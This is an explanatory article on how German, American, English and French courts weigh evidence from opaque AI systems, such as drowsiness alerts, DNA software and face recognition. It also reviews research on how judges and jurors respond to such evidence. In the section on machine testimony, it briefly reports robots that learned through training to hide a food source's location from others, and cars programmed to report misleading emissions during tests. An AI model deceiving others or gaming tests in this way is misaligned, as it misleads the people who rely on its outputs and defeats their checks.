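# How courts should weigh evidence produced by opaque AI systems

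## What AI-generated evidence is and what makes it opaque

AI-generated evidence is information that a computer system has inferred, rather than merely recorded, and that a party offers in court to prove a disputed fact. Examples include a face-recognition match and a DNA program's estimate that a suspect contributed to a mixed bloodstain. Evidence from cameras and scientific instruments has been common in court for well over a century, and by the 1940s American judges were already arguing about a breath tester called the Drunk-O-Meter, as the law professor Andrea Roth recounts in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She thinks the long shift from human to mechanical proof has on the whole made fact-finding more accurate.

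Many of the newer systems, however, are opaque, meaning that neither the court nor the parties can follow how the system gets from input to output. Legal systems control evidence from these systems in two main ways. German courts admit it widely and rely on professional judges, who must give written reasons for what they believe. Courts in the United States and England first decide whether the jury or judge deciding the facts may hear it.

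### A driver and his car's warnings

In 2016 Swiss media reported that a sports car and a motor scooter had collided, seriously injuring the scooter's rider. Prosecutors accused the car's driver of having been unfit to drive. He denied noticing that he was tired. Negligence is enough for this offense under Swiss law, so the prosecutors could answer that he should have noticed, because the car's assistance systems had warned him several times during the journey. Some weeks later he accepted a summary penalty order, which a prosecutor sets and which stands unless the accused asks for a court hearing, so no court examined the alerts.

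Silverman, Arnold and Gless, in *Robot Testimony?* (2024), build a hypothetical trial on these facts and ask what the alerts could have proved. The alerts could show notice, meaning that a warning went off and a careful driver would have heeded it. For that purpose, it matters fairly little whether the system was right. They could also be used to show that the man really was drowsy, which depends entirely on whether the system was right. Silverman and colleagues also raise a weaker interpretation, on which an alert shows only that an average person with such readings would count as drowsy.

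Several alerts help the prosecution prove that the driver was warned more than they help prove that the driver was drowsy. A driver who ignores the fourth warning looks more careless than one who ignores the first. But some people's eyelids droop even when they are fully rested. A system that treats drooping eyelids as a sign of fatigue will repeatedly give these drivers false alerts for the same reason, so four such alerts are hardly stronger evidence of drowsiness than one.

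### Readings, measurements and judgments

Lawyers tend to group the very different kinds of data in a car's memory together as "digital evidence". Silverman and colleagues separate them by how far a person can check them. Raw data are the first digital record of something physical, such as one wheel's rotation speed or the fact that a system was switched on. Sensor readings contain errors, so an expert has to allow for a tolerance, but at least in theory somebody could verify them with a stopwatch or a tape measure.

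Measurement data, or processed data, are calculated from raw data. For example, a car computes its speed by averaging the readings of four wheel sensors. The differences between the readings give the wheel slip, which an expert can use to tell whether the car was skidding and whether the driver still had control. Anyone who has the readings and the algorithm can repeat the calculation.

Evaluative data contain a judgment. A drowsiness detector compares a driver's steering movements, posture, breathing rate or eyelid movements with the examples its makers trained it on, and issues an alert when the signs cross a threshold. Nobody can fully reconstruct that judgment afterwards. The boundaries between evaluative data and other kinds are not sharp, since even a raw reading needs some processing before a human can read it. Silverman and colleagues concede this and compare their scheme to the distinction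 between fact and opinion, which evidence lawyers still find useful.

*AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* (Gless, Lederer and Weigend, 2024) classifies the devices rather than the data. Some devices follow fixed rules and only store what their sensors detect. Others, such as driver-assistance systems and face-recognition software, make inferences by applying patterns learned from training examples to new situations. A few also change how they operate based on what they have processed since leaving the factory.

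Wrist-worn devices illustrate the difference. An expert can explain how a heart rate monitor counts beats, and experiments can show how often the count is right. A smartwatch that warns of an irregular heart rhythm produces something close to a diagnosis. The party relying on that warning would have to establish that the underlying science and the hardware and software design are sound, and that this particular implementation gives accurate results. Because symptoms seldom prove a condition with certainty, an expert would also have to explain how the program handles the uncertainty.

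Gless and colleagues illustrate the problem of self-modifying devices by imagining a lawyer cross-examining a BMW after a collision. The car cannot explain the algorithm that judged the risk of a crash, but the manufacturer has the original. Under further questioning, the car says that it has since changed the algorithm to improve its safety features, and that it cannot report when, how or why. A court that obtained the manufacturer's copy would be studying a different program from the one that ran on the night of the collision.

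### Function creep

Breath testers, radar guns and DNA kits are designed to produce evidence, whereas drowsiness detectors are designed to stop tired drivers from crashing, without criminal trials in mind. Gless drew attention to this contrast in *AI in the Courtroom* (2020). The literature now calls the problem function creep, which means using a device for a purpose it was not built for and has not been fully evaluated for.

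The trouble with using a drowsiness alarm as evidence lies mostly in its threshold, because a setting that is sensible for safety can be a poor one for proof. A car maker may want the alarm to sound at the first sign of fatigue, partly to reduce its own liability, as Gless and colleagues point out. Suppose the alarm also sounds on one trip in ten when the driver is rested. These false alarms do little harm on the road beyond causing some unnecessary breaks, but in court one innocent driver in ten would face a record of supposed drowsiness.

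The European Union made driver-monitoring systems mandatory in new cars from 2022. Manufacturers may configure these systems as they like, provided they meet the minimum standards for putting a car on the market. As far as Silverman and colleagues know, the systems have no baseline for the individual driver, so it is unclear how they would distinguish someone slumped from exhaustion from someone sitting awkwardly after a hard workout. Gless and colleagues also describe a hypothetical detector trained only on test drives by athletic white men, which might classify an Asian woman as drowsy because of her sitting position and the shape of her eyes.

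Even an entirely transparent device can suffer from function creep, meaning use for a purpose it was not designed for. The remedy is to test it for the new use. Google Earth, for example, was not made for criminal courts. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) describes how American courts have admitted its results as evidence of guilt without examining their reliability, even though scientists had measured its error rates for various purposes. In a draft note, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the evidence rules of the US federal courts, lists function creep first among the problems of AI evidence. The note would have judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand.

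### Three sources of opacity

Even if its makers tested a device for the right purpose, it may be impossible to check in a particular case. There are three different reasons for this, and solving one may not help with another.

Trade secrecy makes a system opaque when the people who know how it works will not disclose it. For example, little is public about how different car brands detect drowsiness. The law can compel disclosure in such cases. Silverman and colleagues suggest requiring manufacturers to supply source code, training data, validation results and information about possible programming errors, but say that legislatures or courts must first decide how much protection trade secrets deserve. Disclosure need not be public. In her 2024 chapter, Roth points to how the US Food and Drug Administration tests medicines that may be patentable, and to proposals for trusted intermediaries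 who would examine code in private.

Secrecy can hide real faults. When a software expert reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester used in several US states, he documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect the reading. The court ordered changes to the program but kept the readings in evidence, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that an error had falsified the result in that case. Disclosure exposed the errors and got them corrected, but it helped the defendant already on trial much less.

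Many machine-learning systems are opaque because of their complexity rather than secrecy. Their developers cannot say why a given input led to a given output, and even if a court ordered them to hand over everything, no expert could explain the output from that material without costly reverse engineering. The remaining option is to measure how often the system is right without explaining how it works. A validation study does this by running the system on cases whose correct answers the testers already know. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules takes this approach in its draft note. Under the note, if nobody can explain a process, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party may still establish reliability by having an expert show how the system was trained and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation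 studies.

Roth observed in 2017 that developers often run validation studies under ideal conditions. Police laboratories, however, turn to DNA software for the degraded or complicated samples that human analysts cannot interpret. The figure a program reports is usually a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. A study may establish how often the program wrongly links an innocent person to a stain without establishing whether this figure is off by a factor of ten, because there is no true value to compare it with.

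Missing records are the third source of opacity, and the one that lawyers can do least about once a case has begun. The drowsiness detector records that it issued an alert but does not keep all the measurements that led to it. Gless and colleagues explain that such devices normally discard most of their sensor data because the volume is so large. A disclosure order cannot recover data that no longer exist. In November 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that people accused of speeding have, in principle, a right to inspect the data behind the measurement, including raw data outside the case file. That right covers only stored data. A validation study measures how often alerts of this kind are correct, but it cannot establish whether this one was.

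The remedy has to come earlier, through rules on what a device must record. In 2006 the United States introduced uniform requirements for the accuracy, storage and retrieval of crash data from event data recorders in cars. Regulators in Europe have been working on a comparable storage system for automated driving. Much depends on what such rules require. The American requirements concern the last few seconds before an impact, which helps an expert reconstruct braking but is of little help in determining whether a driver grew tired over an hour. The draft note of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would have judges consider what a system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

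The Swiss case involved all three obstacles. If it had gone to trial, the manufacturer could have disclosed its files, and engineers could have measured how often the alerts coincide with real fatigue. But neither step would have recovered the sensor data on this driver from that journey.

### Is the output testimony?

Common-law courts are wary of hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it states is true. If a passenger had told a police officer that the driver was nodding off, an American prosecutor would normally have to call the passenger to testify so that the defense could cross-examine. The car's alert conveys much the same information, but it is not obvious whether the law should treat it the same way.

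Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* that such output resembles testimony because jurors who rely on it depend on whether its source deserves belief. They can judge the properties of a bloodstained knife for themselves, but they cannot judge a claim that way, whether it comes from a person or a program. Her argument covers output that a party offers as true. It does not cover an alert offered only to show that the driver had notice, just as it would not cover a passenger's warning offered for the same purpose.

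She then compares the familiar weaknesses of human witnesses (insincerity, ambiguity, faulty memory, misperception) with the ways a machine can mislead. Some of these come from its design. Engineers at Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. Most design faults are unintentional, like the coding error in a DNA program that altered the reported match statistics in several Australian cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. Falsehoods can also emerge from training without anyone intending them. In one experiment, robots competing for a food source came to suppress signals that revealed its location to the others.

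Other errors come from the input or from how people operate the device. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct correctly measures the air from the duct but gives the wrong temperature for the room. A breath tester can register alcohol left in the mouth as alcohol from deep in the lungs. Roth counts the thermometer as a case of inarticulateness, her term for output that leads people to a wrong conclusion even though the machine is neither deceptive nor badly designed. A jury may take a witness's "damn sure" to mean ninety-nine percent certain when the witness meant eighty. A diagnostic program that reports the "most likely" cause of death is ambiguous in the same way, and nobody can ask it what probability the phrase stands for. Wear also causes inarticulateness, as when a failing display makes an eight look like a six.

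Roth answers two objections. The first, raised by some lawyers, is that the output is really the programmer's statement. But the programmer saw nothing of the event and, with machine learning, often could not have predicted the result. Roth compares the programmer to a professor who trained an expert witness and so influenced the expert's opinion without being its author. The second objection is that machines do not think. Roth replies that credibility in law is a practical construct, and that the case for testing a source depends on whether testing makes verdicts more accurate, whatever philosophers conclude about machine minds.

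Courts have mostly taken a different approach. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, charged with re-entering the United States illegally, said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labeled marker north of the border. In 2015, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted that the marker was an assertion and would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand. Because a mechanical process had produced it, the court treated it like physical evidence, which the prosecution needed only to authenticate by showing that it was what they claimed. This approach is easier to defend for a map marker than for a drowsiness alert, because plotting coordinates is measurement in the sense of Silverman and colleagues, and anyone with an atlas can repeat it. Authenticating the alert would confirm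 that it came from the car but show almost nothing about whether it was correct.

A more principled objection is that testimony is something a person does, and that courts admit it because that person can be questioned and held responsible for the answer. Under German law only human beings can be witnesses, since a device can neither make a verbal statement nor reply to the judge or the parties. German criminal courts accept four kinds of evidence: witnesses, experts, documents and objects for inspection. An alert might count as an object for inspection if engineers found a standard way of showing its basis, as a radar photograph does for speed. Otherwise, Gless and colleagues think expert testimony is the better route, because a human expert takes responsibility for interpreting the data and the defense can question that expert.

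That makes someone responsible, which is a real gain. But the expert answers for the interpretation and cannot vouch for a step that nobody can trace. Gless and colleagues admit that even the best expert cannot make such evidence more accurate than it is. Roth goes further, warning that an expert who merely repeats a machine's result on the stand may make it seem scrutinized when no one has examined its actual source.

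In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and an AI process cannot be cross-examined. The Committee considers AI output closer to expert opinion and has drafted a rule on that basis, but in May it chose to study the draft further. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as edging toward shelving the project. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School, whose forthcoming article is the subject of Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), instead looks to hearsay law for a solution. He is worried about witnesses who are not experts, and writes that no American evidence rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

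The camps differ less in practice than their dispute over the word suggests. Roth does not want a general ban modeled on the hearsay rule, and by 2024 she was writing that questioning people in court reveals little about a machine. Her opponents do not claim that the output is trustworthy. If anything, a claim with no answerable speaker needs more scrutiny, since nobody faces consequences if it is false. The label has consequences of its own in American criminal trials, because the Constitution entitles the accused to confront the witnesses against him. Elsewhere, Roth's term "machine testimony" works well enough for any factual claim that a machine generates and a party offers as true, whether or not the law calls the machine a witness.

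### Admissibility, weight and proof

Admissibility is whether a court may use an item of evidence. Weight is how far the item, once admitted, should change the fact-finder's belief. The drowsiness alert might be admissible and still weigh very little. In the United States the judge rules on admissibility and the jury, where there is one, decides on weight, so it matters which question a court thinks it is answering. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that many courts had been treating the admissibility requirements for expert testimony as matters of weight, so jurors heard opinions whose reliability no judge had established. Since 2023, the federal rule on experts has stated explicitly that the judge must find those requirements met before admitting the testimony.

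The burden of proof determines which party loses on a point that the evidence doesn't settle. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proving guilt. A party that offers evidence generally also has to show that it is admissible, so a burden of proof can apply twice to the same alert.

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. American judges ask whether the facts on which admissibility depends are more likely than not to be true, which is also the usual standard in civil cases. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge could therefore find it more likely than not that a drowsiness detector is reliable and let the jury hear about its alerts, and the jury could still acquit without contradicting the judge, because it had a reasonable doubt that the driver was too tired to drive on that journey.

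## Free evaluation of evidence and admissibility screening

In a German criminal court, one panel decides both what evidence to hear and what to believe, rather than a judge admitting the alert and a jury weighing it. The panel's professional members must then justify the result in writing.

This arrangement began as a reaction against rigid rules of proof. Before the French Revolution, courts in continental Europe gave each kind of proof a fixed value. A judge generally needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a serious crime, and could order torture to get a confession if he had only strong suspicion. French reformers abolished this system in 1791, when they introduced juries and told jurors to follow their own conviction. The German states adopted the idea during the nineteenth century, and it became part of the national code of criminal procedure of 1877, which is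 still in force in amended form.

English courts had no such scale of values because they left proof to juries. Jurors were laypeople who decided in private and gave no reasons, so from the eighteenth century judges developed rules on what evidence jurors could hear. American courts inherited these rules and later codified them.

### How a German court would handle the alerts

If the driver in the Swiss collision had been tried in Germany, with his car's warnings as the main evidence that he was too tired to drive, the court would have received the case as a dossier. Prosecutors must look for exonerating as well as incriminating evidence, and they collect statements, laboratory findings and expert reports in this dossier. The defense may inspect it by the end of the investigation at the latest. The presiding judge uses it to choose the evidence for trial, but the lay judges do not see it.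 Gless expects that a report on a drowsiness detector would state when the warnings came on and how their intensity changed, but would leave out the software design and the training data.

The court has its own duty to find the truth. Section 244 of the code requires it to take, on its own initiative, all the evidence that matters to the decision, and to appoint an expert when the judges lack the necessary knowledge. A judge with doubts about the detector therefore cannot ignore them just because the defense lawyer failed to raise them. In an American trial, the parties choose the evidence, so a weakness neither lawyer notices usually goes unexamined.

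The defense can also ask for more evidence. The court must agree unless the fact in question is irrelevant or already proved, or the proposed evidence is unobtainable or useless. German courts have rejected as useless a parapsychologist's testimony and an after-the-fact experiment meant to show how drunk a defendant had been. Getting a second expert is harder. The court may refuse if the first opinion has settled the point, unless the first expert's competence is in doubt, the opinion contradicts itself or starts from wrong facts, or the new expert has better means of research. According to Gless, judges are more willing to hear a second expert on a novel technique than on a tool they trust, so the driver would probably have a better chance than someone disputing an established forensic method.

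The alerts would have to reach the court in one of the four permitted forms, most likely as expert testimony. Witnesses must normally testify in person rather than through a transcript of an earlier interview. But most German lawyers do not read this rule as a ban on hearsay, and the expert may rely on information from other people.

Under section 261 of the code, the panel then decides what it believes according to its free conviction, drawn from the whole trial. No rule makes an alert worth more than a passenger's testimony, or treats four alerts as proof, but the panel's conviction still needs a rational basis in the evidence. Experts must follow the accepted methods of their field. If they do, Gless and colleagues explain, judges may adopt scientifically established findings that they cannot verify themselves, as long as the relevant scientific community generally accepts the underlying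 principles. This rule is generous to opaque systems, because a judge could rely on a detector that nobody in the courtroom understands, provided that specialists trust the method.

In Germany, lay judges take part in nearly all trials except those for petty offenses, and they deliberate with the professional judges on both fact and law. On some panels they form the majority, though they rarely outvote the professionals. Because a professional judge is present to explain what a piece of evidence can and cannot prove, lawmakers have seen little need to keep weak evidence from laypeople.

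After the verdict, the professional judges write a judgment explaining which evidence convinced them and why. Assumptions and speculation are not enough. An appeal court will reverse if the judgment contradicts itself or does not sufficiently explain a finding. When a regional court has tried a serious crime, the appeal usually goes to the Federal Court of Justice, which reviews the written judgment for legal errors without hearing the witnesses again. These errors include gaps in the reasoning and conclusions that contradict logic or established science.

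French law follows the same principle under the name *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. Jurors in the assize courts, which try the most serious crimes, are told that the law asks only whether they are inwardly convinced. For two centuries they did not have to give reasons. Since 2012 the court has had to record the main grounds for its verdict, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the accused must be able to understand why they were convicted.

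### What an American judge keeps from the jury

An American judge would screen the alerts in stages before any juror heard of them. Relevance is easy to establish, because Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only that an item have some tendency to make a disputed fact more or less probable. The prosecutor would then authenticate the record by offering enough evidence to support a finding that it came from this car. The judge would also apply the separate federal test for expert evidence. If necessary, the judge can settle these preliminary questions in a hearing without the jury, and may consider material that the jury could not see.

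Under Rule 403, a judge may still exclude evidence that passes all this if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. The word "substantially" favors admission, and courts tend to apply the rule narrowly. Gless and colleagues give the example of close-up photographs of a victim with 53 stab wounds. Defense counsel could object that such pictures would inflame a jury, but in the military case the example comes from, the court held that the trial judge had properly admitted them. The worry with the alerts would be that they mislead the jury. Gless and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to give technical output more credit than it deserves, and think a judge could exclude evidence on that ground.

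The jury weighs whatever remains as freely as a German panel does. The big difference is that jurors deliberate without a judge and give no reasons for their verdict. With few exceptions, Rule 606 bars them from testifying later about their deliberations. An appeal court can ask whether the judge was wrong to admit the alerts, and whether a rational jury could have convicted on the evidence as a whole. It cannot find out whether these jurors convicted because of the alerts, or whether they mistook a warning about average drivers for a measurement of this driver.

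English juries also give no reasons for their verdicts, but the controls applied before the verdict are looser. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings unfair. Judges also sum up the evidence before the jurors retire and may point out its weaknesses, which American federal judges seldom do. But juries hear only a small share of English cases. Magistrates, most of them volunteers without a law degree, try the great majority of criminal charges and decide both what to admit and what to believe. Judges sitting alone decide nearly all civil trials and give full reasons. In most English courtrooms, the same body therefore does both jobs, as in Germany, although the law of evidence still reflects the needs of a jury.

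### Can trained judges discount a bad output?

The main argument for free proof is that excluding evidence discards information. If judges can correctly discount weak evidence, hearing it does no harm and may help. The argument depends on whether judges can do this, whether their written reasons make mistakes visible, and whether appeal courts can act on those mistakes.

The inquisitorial trial assumes that professional judges start out impartial and have enough experience to spot unreliable evidence, which Gless describes as idealistic. Experience with lying witnesses does little to prepare judges to evaluate a classifier. The inquisitorial trial also places a lot of trust in state laboratories that work closely with prosecutors. Gless adds that when a system has run smoothly in daily life, judges may be especially skeptical of a defendant who challenges it.

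Research on judges and algorithms mostly concerns risk scores, which predict a defendant's future conduct and are not evidence of a past act, so it applies only loosely to fact-finding. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes several studies in which people frequently overrode the recommendations, so blind deference does not seem to be the usual failing. But people can override a score without having spotted an error in it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice in the sentencing decisions they examined. The review also cites 2025 research in which a subset of judges outperformed the recommendations, which suggests that the others did not. If German judges behaved similarly with drowsiness alerts, the weight they gave an alert could depend partly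 on the driver's personal characteristics.

The evidence is also weak. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in this field and judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias.

The duty to give reasons works best with evidence that a judge can reason about. A judge who believes a passenger has to explain why the passenger was credible, and a reader can compare that explanation with the rest of the judgment. A judge who relies on the alert can write little more than that the system issued it and an expert vouched for systems of that kind. *Could Robot Judges Believe?* (Gless, 2023) describes the Swiss case, in which nobody could recreate the driver's condition, so a judge would have had to accept the machine's "belief" that he was unfit or discard the evidence.

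Gless was responding to the evidence scholar Sarah Summers, who argues that a judge's belief counts in law only if it results from a fair procedure. Gless concludes that criminal proof fails if it rests on a system that cannot explain its output, because accuracy alone does not make a trial fair. This standard is demanding, since German judges already rely on human experts whose findings they cannot check. However, the defense can ask a human expert to explain a finding, which it cannot do with the detector.

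Gless reports the concern that judges, who know what an appeal court looks for, may write formulaic judgments that survive review but give little thought to the particular case. The appeal court works mostly from the written judgment, so it cannot supply what the reasons leave out. It would notice if the trial court ignored a conflict between the alerts and the testimony of a witness who had been talking to the driver, but it would miss a detector error if the judgment described the output coherently and cited an accepted method.

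Written judgments, however, make it easier to trace the effects of a faulty detector. If engineers discovered years later that the detector misread drivers with drooping eyelids, lawyers could search German judgments for convictions that relied on it. American jury verdicts don't record which evidence the jurors relied on, so lawyers would have to reconstruct from transcripts what the jurors had heard, and could only guess whether it had mattered.

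Neither kind of control does much to protect the many defendants whose cases never reach a contested trial. Gless notes that Germany and the United States both resolve most criminal cases through some form of bargain, and the Swiss driver accepted his penalty without a hearing.

### Do jurors overvalue machines?

The strongest argument for screening is accountability, because jury secrecy makes it nearly impossible to correct a misunderstanding after the verdict. The other main argument is that jurors give machine output more credit than it deserves. Lawyers have often asserted this without testing it on jurors. The works that Gless and colleagues cite for automation bias include a 1998 study of decision-making in aircraft cockpits.

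Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) tested this directly in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*. They recruited American adults online to read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the scene was a comparison between a bullet found there and a gun found in a car. A firearms examiner reported that the bullets matched, that they did not match, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Some participants also read that an algorithm had compared the bullets and given a score between 0 and 1, and read testimony from someone who had helped develop it. Some saw photographs and charts. The analysis covered the 569 participants who passed both attention checks, 259 of whom had read about the algorithm.

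The examiner's conclusion made a large difference to the verdict. After a match, 62 percent of participants voted to convict, compared with 7 percent after an inconclusive result and 5 percent after an elimination. Rogers and Vanderplas detected no effect of the algorithm on ratings of credibility or reliability, and it made little difference to participants' estimates of guilt. Participants also did not seem to mistake the match score for the probability that Cole was guilty, which had been one of the worries. Those who acquitted despite a match distinguished between the gun and its owner. On average, they put the chance that Cole's gun had fired the bullet at about 76 percent and the chance that he had committed the crime at 60 percent.

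However, the experiment had little room to find an effect. About 89 percent of participants put the examiner's comparison in the top two reliability categories, so an algorithm could hardly raise their confidence further. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment did not test whether jurors would follow a machine over a human expert.

Research on medical negligence has examined disagreement between radiologists and AI systems. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The detailed figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which has a commercial interest in radiology software. When an AI system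 had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0 percent when the AI system had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent.

Mock jurors evidently judged the radiologist against the AI system, but they were less severe when they learned how often it raised false alarms. When jurors were told that half of the system's positive findings were wrong, only 48.8 percent found the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the system had caught.

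This is encouraging for anyone who would rather inform jurors than exclude evidence, but the participants already knew that the bleed was real. The study was designed so that the machine was right, and the participants were deciding whom to blame. A juror in the drowsiness case has to decide whether the alert was right.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up in which the same team varied how the radiologist had worked. Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI alert. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had first read it independently, although the mistake was the same. People seem to care whether a human exercised independent judgment. An expert witness who has done more than pass on the machine's answer may therefore gain credibility,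 whether or not the extra work improved the answer.

Machine output can bias people who have to make an identification themselves. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a highly accurate face-recognition system. Only 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches. People were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or just its yes-or-no decision, but their answers shifted toward "match". This shift is dangerous when a juror compares a defendant with a figure on security footage, because a false match incriminates an innocent person.

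Jurors also respond poorly to numbers. Rogers and Vanderplas recount a 2018 experiment by Garrett and colleagues with fingerprint software that reports a likelihood ratio, as DNA programs do. Participants' estimates of how likely the defendant was to be the source did not differ significantly whether the ratio was 10 or 100,000. They must therefore have greatly overvalued the ratio of 10, greatly undervalued the ratio of 100,000, or both.

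The same thing happens with human testimony. CSAFE, an American research center for forensic statistics, reports an experiment in which 1,260 people read a case involving firearms evidence. A declared match raised the rate of guilty verdicts. Changing the wording of the examiner's conclusion mostly had no effect, except for the most cautious phrase, that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun.

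Jurors may give more weight to a good explanation than to the number. In the mock trials of *The Message or the Messenger*, the odds of a guilty vote, which the testimony favored, were 1.88 times as high for each additional point of satisfaction with the expert's explanation. Whether the expert held a bachelor's degree or a doctorate made no significant difference. The jurors rated their own satisfaction, so some may have liked the explanation because it had convinced them. The pattern is still worrying for opaque systems, because a fluent expert can give a satisfying account of the general method without knowing why the system produced a particular output.

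People do not always trust a machine more than a person. In two preregistered experiments with about 1,730 Japanese participants each, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* found that participants showed no preference for either adviser when a human judge and an AI system recommended different sentences for murder. Mitigating circumstances did change their sentences, and *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a 2026 reanalysis, likewise found that the facts of the case affected participants' sentences while the source of the advice did not. Sentencing is a moral judgment as well as a factual one, but *Man and machine* cites laboratory work on factual predictions by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), whose participants changed their answer in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*,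 a student project and so weaker evidence, participants lost confidence in an expert after learning that the expert had used AI.

Almost all of this work tested individuals who read short accounts on a screen and did not deliberate as a real jury would. It gives little support to the idea that jurors are generally too impressed by machine evidence. There is better evidence for a narrower worry, that jurors react strongly to the word "match" and hardly at all to the figure that shows how strong the match is as evidence. Screening does not solve this problem, because once a judge has admitted a likelihood ratio of 10, the jury may treat it much as it would treat one of 100,000.

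### The polygraph and the overlap between the systems

Under free evaluation, a German court can still refuse to hear some evidence. A polygraph records bodily reactions during questioning so that an examiner can infer whether the person is lying. In December 1998 the Federal Court of Justice called it "a completely unsuitable means of proof", because the method for recording and interpreting the reactions had no adequate scientific basis. The wording comes from section 244, which lists the grounds on which a court may refuse a request for evidence. Although the ruling formally concerned the usefulness of a kind of proof, in practice it worked like an exclusionary rule, since a trial court could refuse a polygraph without weighing the result.

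The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result earlier in 1998, in *United States v. Scheffer*. An airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine wanted to tell his court-martial that he had passed a polygraph test. The Court upheld a military rule that banned polygraph evidence, because there was no consensus on its reliability. Four of the nine justices added a reason that a German court would hardly need: jurors might trust the examiner too much and stop judging credibility for themselves. Four others, in an opinion by Justice Kennedy, declined to join that part because they thought it underestimated jurors.

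The country known for free proof bans polygraphs more strictly than the United States, where some federal appeals courts have abandoned blanket exclusion and let trial judges decide case by case. Gless also observes that most American courts hesitate to scrutinize technology the public already regards as safe, even though they have formal hearings for that purpose. American scholars have nonetheless argued vigorously about faulty breath testers and mistaken DNA matches, while in 2020 she saw no comparable debate in Europe.

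American jurors also weigh evidence freely. No rule fixes the weight of a DNA match or an alert, so jurors are as free as German judges under section 261, but they do not have to explain their reasoning. American judges who sit without a jury are closer to German judges. Gless and colleagues write that American judges need not justify their factual findings, but this is too broad for the federal courts. A federal judge who tries a case alone must state findings of fact in a civil case, and must do so in a criminal case if a party asks in time. The evidence rules also apply in these trials, although a judge who excludes an item has usually seen it already and must disregard it.

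Like the polygraph, the drowsiness detector infers an inner condition from outward signs. Gless thinks courts may find it harder to dismiss such systems as they improve, and cites research in which a detector predicted sleepiness-related crashes with 96 percent accuracy, though the drivers were playing a computer game. A German court would have to decide whether such results distinguish the detector from the polygraph, and section 261 does not specify how accurate a detector must be.

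## How reliable a system must be before its output is admitted

In American courts, the party offering evidence from a drowsiness detector must show the judge that it meets a minimum standard of accuracy, called a reliability threshold, before the jury hears it. The law doesn't set this threshold at a specific figure. Courts apply one of two tests. Federal courts all use the same one, and in state courts the test depends on the state.

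### General acceptance and the judge's own inquiry

The older test comes from a case about a precursor of the polygraph. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to tell the jury that his blood pressure during questioning showed he was truthful. The trial judge refused, and in 1923 the appeals court agreed, holding that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field before an expert may rely on it in court.

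Under *Frye*, the judge decides which specialists are competent to assess a method and whether they generally accept it, and does not have to decide whether it works. This is convenient with opaque systems because a judge can survey expert opinion about a program without understanding it. But the result depends heavily on whose opinion counts. Support for the New York City medical examiner's program for interpreting DNA mixtures came largely from the office that developed it. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the program's results without a hearing on general acceptance.

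The test can also hurt defendants. In 2024 a judge in Washington State refused to let Joshua Puloka, who was charged with three murders, show the jury a cellphone video that his expert had enhanced with AI software. Forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique.

The Supreme Court abandoned the *Frye* test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The lower courts had excluded the families' experts, who relied partly on a reanalysis of published studies, because their field did not generally accept that method. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, do not require general acceptance, and that trial judges must decide whether an expert's reasoning is sound and fits the facts. It suggested asking whether the method has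 been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether its field accepts it.

Rule 702 now contains the federal test. The party calling the expert must show that the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder and that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Most states follow *Daubert* or something close to it, while New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington are among those that kept *Frye*.

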